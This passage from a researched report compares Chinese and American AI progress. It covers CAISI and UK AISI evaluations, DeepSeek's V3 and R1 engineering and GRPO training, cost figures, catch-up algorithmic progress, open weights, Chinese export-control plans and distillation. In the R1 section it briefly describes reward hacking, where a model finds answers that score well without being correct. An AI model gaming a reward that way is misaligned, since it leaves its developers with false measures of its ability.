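In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford (2025), who develops open models, calls the 2025 evaluation a political attack on open science. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce and did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama.

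The complaint about open models is only partly right, because CAISI left out Llama but included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss in everything except hacking. Private tests are a harder problem, because keeping the questions secret keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. For example, PortBench could contain a fault that happens to hurt Chinese models, and nobody outside CAISI would know.

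ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to make sure it was running V4 Pro properly. These are partial checks on CAISI's results, and the best support comes from measurements by other groups. V4 Pro is about nine months behind on the ECI, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, as it did on CAISI's hacking tests.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks can also be criticized. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models hides which abilities are being compared. CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation illustrates this problem, with one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning but three for mathematics. If CAISI's weights apply to the evaluation's nine tests, three of them (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) made up half of the total.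 Committing to the tests in advance prevents cherry-picking afterwards, but it doesn't make the original selection neutral. A different reasonable selection could have produced a gap longer or shorter than eight months.

The cost comparisons are also narrow, and their results depend largely on which American model is chosen. CAISI looked for a similarly capable American model at a competitive price. Hartford says CAISI gave no method for its 2025 claim, but according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI explained why it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of doing so. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which matched it in hacking, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Customers may therefore save little by choosing DeepSeek over a small American model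 but a lot by choosing it over a large one.

Critics also distrust an American agency that judges America's rivals. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, fed that suspicion in 2025 by saying that the DeepSeek evaluation showed "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) points out that the evaluation did not cover V3.2, which DeepSeek had released that week. Lutnick's claim also goes further than CAISI's scores, in which V3.1 beat Opus 4 at mathematics. But CAISI has published results that are awkward for American companies, including V4 Pro's lower costs, so its scores deserve more trust than the political statements that accompany them.

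### Why one gap widened while the other narrowed

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, and The Decoder both interpret CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but CAISI does not state this in its written findings on V4 Pro. The Decoder contrasts the chart with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap stayed roughly constant. Two months later, UK AISI reported that the gap in hacking had narrowed.

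Much of the difference comes from which skills were tested. When R1 appeared in January 2025, it was less than three months behind on the ECI, so a trend starting there was likely to show a widening gap. But R1 was very bad at hacking. In CAISI's tests it solved 58 per cent of the OTIS-AIME mathematics problems but only 17 per cent of the Cybench hacking tasks. Chinese developers therefore started much further behind in hacking, and by mid-2026 they had closed a good part of that gap. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, which put it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, fit this account.

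The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in capability, as in CAISI's chart, or in months, as UK AISI does. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, released in April. GPT-5.5 more than doubled the gap in capability, but V4 Pro was still about as good as GPT-5, so it remained eight months behind. The gap in months would grow only if Chinese developers were slow to match GPT-5.5.

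UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat them. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the best American models, which the agencies did not name. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

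Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The agencies did not estimate the lag in months and called the results preliminary.

A newer Chinese model may have caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which cites this report without naming the American developer, concluded that Chinese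 models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. The developer has commercial reasons to stress the danger of a free Chinese rival, and its claim concerns only one skill. If the claim is right, though, Chinese developers matched the April jump about as quickly as they had matched earlier American models on UK AISI's tests.

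## DeepSeek's releases of 2025 as a case of catching up

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek also published its weights and a long account of the training. In its papers from December 2024 to December 2025, DeepSeek explained much of how it caught up and, in the last of them, why it thought open models were falling behind again.

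### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market and gave it slower links to other chips to comply with the American export rules of 2022.

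V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" network uses all of them. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers each contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for relevance to the token, selects the top eight and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, for any one token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1-405B uses eleven times as many, yet V3's base model beat Llama's on most of DeepSeek's tests.

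This design wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only its chance of selection. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises the bonus of underused ones. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, this change raised the score on a programming test from 40 to 46 per cent and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by one point.

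DeepSeek also reduced the amount of memory V3 needs. To write each token, a model uses all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For each token it stores "keys", which determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and "values", which hold the information the token passes on. At V3's size, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress these into 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values. V3 stores another 64 numbers to record the token's position, making 576 in total, or about one fifty-seventh of the original. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a smaller saving, of up to 93.3 per cent, but any such figure depends on the version of attention chosen for comparison. Compression mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. It probably made R1 cheaper to train as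 well, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write millions of long answers.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a large batch is extreme, the software has to stretch the scale to fit it, and many small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so an extreme value affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 loses accuracy when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

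The experts sit on many different machines, and without further work the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that lets the chips do both at once, and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. It had already used expert layers and compressed attention in V2, the model that caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024. V3 and the low cost that surprised people a month later therefore came from several rounds of engineering.

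### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without showing it any worked solutions. The model received a question and wrote its reasoning and then its answer in a set format. A program compared the answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because in long training runs a model tends to find answers that score well without being right, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

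For each question the model wrote 16 answers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then rated each answer against the rest of its group. If answer i has reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model gives four answers, 408, 398, 418 and 384, all in the right format. Only the first is correct, so the rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out. If three answers had been correct, each would have had +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, gives every answer an advantage of zero and teaches it nothing.

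The algorithm next adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

Here ρ is the adjusted model's probability of writing the answer, divided by the model's probability when it wrote the answer. Raising ρ increases the total when A is positive and reduces it when A is negative, so training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function holds ρ between two limits, which removes any benefit from raising ρ above the upper limit for a good answer in one round. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

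DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. The older standard algorithm trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward, and rates each answer against that prediction. GRPO instead rates each answer against the average reward of its group, so it doesn't need the memory and compute for a second network. Guo and colleagues found that the older algorithm came close to GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is this saving in memory and compute.

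R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer and it went back over its work more often, with words such as "wait" and "check" becoming five to seven times as common. But the model mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing.

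DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults. It took thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, rewrote them in a readable style with the help of V3 and human annotators, and trained V3's base model on them. It then put the new model through a round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language, and used it to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek trained the base model again on these solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning. For tasks that no program could check, it used neural networks to score answers, but only for the last 400 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

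### R1 beside o1

The table shows some of the results that DeepSeek published, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Subject | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
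| GPQA Diamond | Science | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and short programming problems. It trailed o1 in science and code editing, and by 17 points in recalling facts, which a model learns mostly in pre-training. On SWE-Bench Verified, R1 matched o1 but scored only 7 points higher than V3. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because software tests take a long time to run.

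DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have run the tests differently. R1 may also have memorized some test questions. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question, but it admits that this filter misses paraphrases. Memorization is less likely on LiveCodeBench, where R1 scored slightly higher than o1, because the problems date from August 2024 to January 2025 and V3's pre-training data ends in July 2024.

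### What the cost figures cover

The claim that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for about $6 million comes from the V3 report. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The table combines the two sets of figures, which DeepSeek calculated using an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
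|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The pre-training figure is plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3. To finish in 2.66 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations a second, which is about a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers.

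But the table covers only the final runs. DeepSeek says that its V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. The $10,000 for V3's post-training leaves out the cost of training an early R1-series model whose reasoning examples DeepSeek used. The R1 figures leave out trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on a different type of chip.

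Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. They would have cost around $1 billion. If the report is right, the chips together could have done V3's final training run in about 56 hours, which leaves time for many experiments. Amodei could not confirm the number, and some of the chips were reportedly H20s, which are less efficient for training.

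Comparisons between DeepSeek's costs and American ones often use figures that cover different things. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* puts R1's cost next to a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covered only the last stage of training, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train allows a fairer comparison. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's final run was roughly four to nine times cheaper. That is a large saving, but far smaller than the one implied by comparing $6 million with the billions that American companies spend on all their operations.

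### How people read the release

In the last week of January, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. Investors feared that cheap Chinese models would threaten the leading AI companies and Nvidia, their chip supplier. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The comparison fits the surprise but not the order of events, because the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while DeepSeek came second with a model roughly level with o1 on some tests.

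Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. In his essay, published the same day, Amodei argued for stricter controls and denied that DeepSeek had departed from the normal trend.

Amodei bases his case on a guess that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year. Matching an American model about a year old should then cost a third to a quarter as much as the original. He thought V3 was enough worse than those models to halve the expected cost again, so as little as an eighth of the original cost would be normal. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions, he concluded that V3 was at best in line with the trend.

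That conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. Amodei also mentions a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms brought a gain of 1.68 times a year. At that rate, the normal yearly saving would be 3.4 times instead of eight, and V3 would have beaten the trend if Claude had cost more than $19 million, as it probably did. The older rate leaves out better hardware and is probably too slow for 2024, so Amodei may well be right, but not by as wide a margin as his essay suggests. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Still, he conceded that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations" and that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

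The V3 report partly supports Brookings on export controls. DeepSeek put a lot of work into managing the traffic between chips, which was more of a problem because the H800 has slower links. But expert layers, compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip, and Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds such savings. He also believed that DeepSeek had only two to three times fewer chips than the major American companies, too small a difference to have forced it into a new way of working. The case cannot settle the argument, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built without the controls.

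Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he said essentially replicated o1. In his view, reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and predicted it would end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

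### What followed in 2025

DeepSeek updated R1 in May and released V3.1 in August, an experimental version of V3.2 in September and V3.2 itself in December. Its progress slowed after R1. DeepSeek's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 6.6 points in the four weeks from V3 to R1, but it took more than ten months to rise by another 6.8 points, from R1 to V3.2. The best American score rose by 10.4 points in those ten months, so the gap widened.

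DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". The company attributed this to the large amount of computation that attention requires on long texts, too little compute for post-training, and weak performance on tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps.

DeepSeek tried to fix all three with V3.2. In long texts, a scoring step that takes little compute selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this makes the main calculation for the last token about 60 times smaller. To train the model to use tools, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks. It also spent over 10 per cent as much on post-training as on pre-training. The share had been 0.2 per cent for V3, and R1's extra training came to 5.5 per cent of V3's pre-training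 hours.

This growth fits Amodei's prediction that companies would quickly spend more on reasoning. It fits the fears of Nvidia's investors less well, because DeepSeek did not conclude from its success that it needed less compute. But Amodei was wrong if he meant that soon only a few rich companies would be able to make good reasoning models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all made good ones over the next eighteen months, though they usually trailed the American frontier by more than R1 had.

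According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, on reasoning tests the finished model performed about as well as GPT-5, and a variant that reasons for longer matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the Epoch AI index, which covers more subjects, V3.2 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5, which was then almost four months old.

DeepSeek caught up fastest where it had advantages that followers do not always have. It had published a suitable algorithm before OpenAI previewed o1, it had a strong new base model by the end of 2024, programs could check the answers, and the final training cost less than $300,000. DeepSeek could not copy o1's reasoning traces because OpenAI kept them hidden. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it must have helped that OpenAI had shown the approach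 worked. R1 did much worse where these advantages were missing, such as on questions about obscure facts and in later American hacking tests. The case is good evidence that a capable follower can reproduce a new training approach within months of the leader's first product. It does little to show that the overall gap closed, because R1 matched o1 on only some tests and DeepSeek itself thought the gap was growing by the end of 2025.

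## How published methods and open weights spread

DeepSeek published its methods and its weights, so anyone could use them, including the American companies it was chasing. Followers trying to catch up can lawfully use published methods and open weights, but leaders can use them too, so it isn't obvious that either one shortens the gap.

### Which kinds of help close a gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is about developers whose rivals have ten times as much compute. Chinese startups are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such a developer can invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. These options close the gap only if they help the developer with less compute more than the one with more. If a new method halves everyone's training costs, the larger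 developer keeps its tenfold advantage.

A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek developed its compressed attention under such a shortage. Companies with huge training runs may also avoid risky ideas, because a failure costs them more. But Epoch AI thinks richer developers probably still invent faster. They spend most of their compute on experiments, which are the only way to find out whether a method that works in a small model also works in a large one. A review by University of Chicago researchers, reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

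Some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10^16. A company that can afford larger runs can therefore gain more from the same published method.

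Epoch AI expects training on a rival's outputs to help poorer developers most, perhaps narrowing a tenfold gap severalfold. It is more doubtful about copying methods, although developers have sometimes copied them very quickly.

### Copying from an outline

At the end of 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related proteins, that one of its components handled rotations in space consistently, and that DeepMind had trained the whole system together. The exact architecture, the training objective and many of the training techniques remained secret until DeepMind published them on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

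Epoch AI read the accuracy of RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 off a published chart as 80.3 and 90.2 per cent. By a rough estimate, RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute. An outline of AlphaFold 2's method was enough for the RoseTTAFold team to come within about ten points of its accuracy, and the missing details may account for much of the remaining gap.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. Even if that is true, the real delay was longer, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Followers may also have used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and ten times that for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

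Knowing that something is possible saves a follower a lot of searching. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each needs its own large experiment. A laboratory needs five or six experiments on average to find the one that works. If a rival's product narrows the choice to two approaches, the average falls to one or two. The product also removes the risk that none of the ten works, which might have kept the laboratory from starting. The newsletter AI Under Heaven quotes an unnamed source who says that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

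Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three more months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to improve further. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do their own research. American companies can also copy Chinese ones.

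These are good reasons to think a poorer developer will struggle to catch up, but they don't show that it must fall far behind. To stay seven months behind, a follower only has to match a seven-month-old model, and the compute needed to do that falls quickly.

### Catch-up algorithmic progress

*Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the rate of decline in the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, apart from any increase in compute. Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's models to make training data. It is also easier to measure, because to measure frontier progress, researchers must work out how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them,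 usually by extrapolating from small models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates the saving with a simple formula:

C = k log F + b.

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. The constant k determines how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes. Their averages were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall.

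*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. For each of a series of score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis index, the author found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

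The last column of the table shows how long a tenfold fall would take at each rate.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Months for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 15 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× | 13 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, least compute at each level (median) | 10× | 2–400× | 12 |
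| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× | 12 |
| MIRI, least compute at each level (median) | 16× | 2–30,000× | 10 |
| MIRI, least compute at each level (weighted average) | 57× | 2–30,000× | 7 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 2–200× | 9 |

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main estimate in order to relate a model's capability to the compute in its own training run. MIRI includes them because followers do learn from existing models, which makes sense for a study of catching up. But this difference explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. When the researchers behind the *Rosetta Stone* paper put distilled models back into their formula, the estimate was about fivefold, slightly lower than before.

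The choice of method matters more. When the same researchers looked for the least compute used to reach each level of performance, as MIRI did, their median was tenfold, not far from MIRI's sixteenfold. They considered this approach unreliable because a few unusual models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year would bring a 240-million-fold improvement, so it is more likely that Grok 4 used compute inefficiently.

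MIRI's average has the same weakness. One threshold, at which compute fell 30,000-fold a year, raises the weighted average from about 25 to 57. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, skewed MIRI's results. MIRI's author removed both and still got an average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. Shah accepted this correction but still thought that such a wide spread of results made the method unreliable. Their forecasts for the following year were closer, with Shah's implying a thirteenfold fall and the author's a twentyfold fall.

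*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40 times a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and costs users more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. A rate of 10 to 20 times a year seems the most reasonable estimate from all this evidence, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

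Chinese developers usually took six to nine months to overtake an American record-holder on the ECI. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a year to catch up without adding any compute, or about eight months if its compute tripled each year. The observed lag roughly matches these estimates, so it doesn't need an unusual explanation. Published papers don't necessarily account for all of the catching up, because MIRI's figures cover every channel, including training on rivals' outputs.

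Papers may contribute less to "algorithmic" progress than the term suggests. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold each year, it would have fallen about a millionfold over that time. Changes in model design seem too small to explain such a large drop. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains most of the improvement, and developers seldom publish their data. A follower can learn from a paper that careful filtering helps, but it still has to assemble its own good dataset.

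### What a download provides

Open weights let a follower skip work that a paper only describes. A developer can train a finished model further for its own purposes. Anyone who started from V3's published base model, for example, could avoid most of the cost of R1. The developer can also use the model to generate training examples on its own computers, where the original company cannot cut off access. Or it can copy the architecture and train new weights from scratch, which saves many design experiments.

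ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models usually release the weights but keep their training data, data-preparation software and training code private. Without these, a follower can adapt the model but cannot repeat the original training with one decision changed, which is how researchers find out why a method works. The licence may also limit what users can do with the weights, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

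Developers have built on open models from both countries. In 2023 the Beijing startup 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's Llama for its Yi-34B model, but trained its own weights. DeepSeek later trained two Llama models on answers from its R1 model and published the resulting models. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained R1's weights further to answer questions on subjects that China censors, and released the result as R1 1776. Designs also spread within China. Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely follows the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, including its compressed attention, but has 384 experts per layer instead of 256.

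None of these cases involved downloading the best American model of the day, which was closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and Epoch AI scored it nine points lower than GPT-5. A Chinese laboratory trying to match GPT-5 therefore could not start from American weights of similar quality. Open weights probably help Chinese laboratories keep up with one another more than they help them catch up with the American frontier. They also give smaller American companies a strong model to build on, which slightly favours America.

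### Moves towards closed release

American companies began withholding methods and weights before Chinese ones did. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and data. Meta was the main exception among the large American developers. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark only through an interface. According to Epoch AI, Meta still planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Google released the weights of a smaller model, Gemma 4, that month.

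Other groups copied AlphaFold 2, which suggests that this secrecy will slow followers down but not stop them. Even when a company hides its methods, selling a product shows others that it can be built.

Chinese companies have changed their policies on publishing models more than once. After R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights in November 2026, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before release. A developer who downloads such a model may therefore get a less capable one than the company could have built.

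The Chinese government has become more cautious too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reports that officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai at meetings in the summer of 2026. Its sources are unnamed, and two of them said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones.

A public proposal followed on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology want companies to obtain a licence before they export the weights or private source code of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

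- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** This could be for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an official ranking.

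The last threshold could cover almost any leading Chinese model. The parameter limit will also affect more models as they grow. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft falls well short of a ban on open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rule takes effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it also leaves out access through programming interfaces. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let companies export once they had registered.

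Registration is already compulsory, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministries have not settled which activities it covers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. In early December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

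Automatic licences would change little at first, but they would give Beijing a simple way to stop a particular release later. Blocking releases would clearly hurt foreign companies that build on Chinese models. It could also hurt Chinese developers, who can download the weights their domestic rivals publish. If the strongest models were no longer published, laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai would need another way to learn from DeepSeek.

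## Experiments on training one model from another's answers

A laboratory that cannot download a rival's model can still ask it questions and train its own model on the answers. This is a kind of distillation, in which the rival's model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. Experiments with it have worked surprisingly well. In one, training on fewer than a thousand answers from R1 more than tripled a smaller model's score on a mathematics competition. But nearly all the students were small and nearly all the tests were short, so the results are weaker evidence of what distillation does for a company trying to match the best American model.

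### The original method

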